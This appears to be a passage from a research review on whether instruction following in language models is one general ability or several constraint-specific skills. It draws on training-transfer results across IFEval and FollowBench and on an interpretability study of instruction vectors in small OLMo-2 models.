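The evidence that instruction following is a single ability comes mainly from scale and transfer. Larger models followed altered instructions better on all three of Farajidizaji and Raina's tasks, even though picking a wrong option and doubling a number have little in common. Training on one kind of instruction can also improve performance on another. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on Conifer without its added format and number constraints, it scored 48.6% on IFEval, compared with 43.4% without Conifer and 50.8% with the full dataset. IFEval consists largely of format and number constraints, so most of the gain seems to have come from training on other kinds, though some of the remaining examples may have included format or number constraints.

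The same experiment also supports the other reading. Conifer contains two types of feedback. In one, GPT-4 explains how its answer meets constraints on format and numbers, and in the other it points out which constraints a model's answer broke. Without either, the model scored 44.2% on IFEval and 43.5% on FollowBench. Adding only the explanations raised IFEval to 49.4% but left FollowBench almost unchanged at 43.7%. If both tests measured one ability, a gain of five points on one should have shown up more clearly on the other. The poor transfer from IFEval to IFBench also supports this reading, as does the finding that compliance with structural constraints declines faster than compliance with lexical ones when prompts contain many constraints.

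Research on the internal workings of models gives some support to both views. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave small OLMo-2 models the same word with different instructions, such as to state an adjective's antonym ("hot" for "cold") or its comparative ("colder"). They copied the model's internal state at the end of the instruction and inserted it into a run in which a filler token had replaced the instruction. This made the right answer more likely, so the copied state must have carried information about what to do. The researchers call these states instruction vectors.

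A simple classifier identified the model's task from the vectors with more than 98% accuracy. This worked for both base and aligned models, which fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that base models already match answers to instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that alignment training enables models to use the vectors to select a route through the rest of the network. The early layers worked in nearly the same way for different instructions, while the later layers differed by task.

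That looks like a shared first stage followed by separate skills, but the evidence is limited. The researchers traced the routes only in models with one billion parameters, and early layers may process almost any text in the same way. Their instructions mostly name a task, with at most a simple condition on the output such as printing "yes" or "no", so the results provide little evidence about constraints such as a word limit.

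The evidence fits a partial separation between instruction following and task skill better than complete separation or none. Models may have a general ability to notice an instruction and keep following it while writing, but each constraint may also require its own skill, such as counting or spelling. This would explain why a reminder at the end of the reasoning helped Qwen3-32B with constraints it could already meet, and why models that retain the word limit still need an external counter to meet it.
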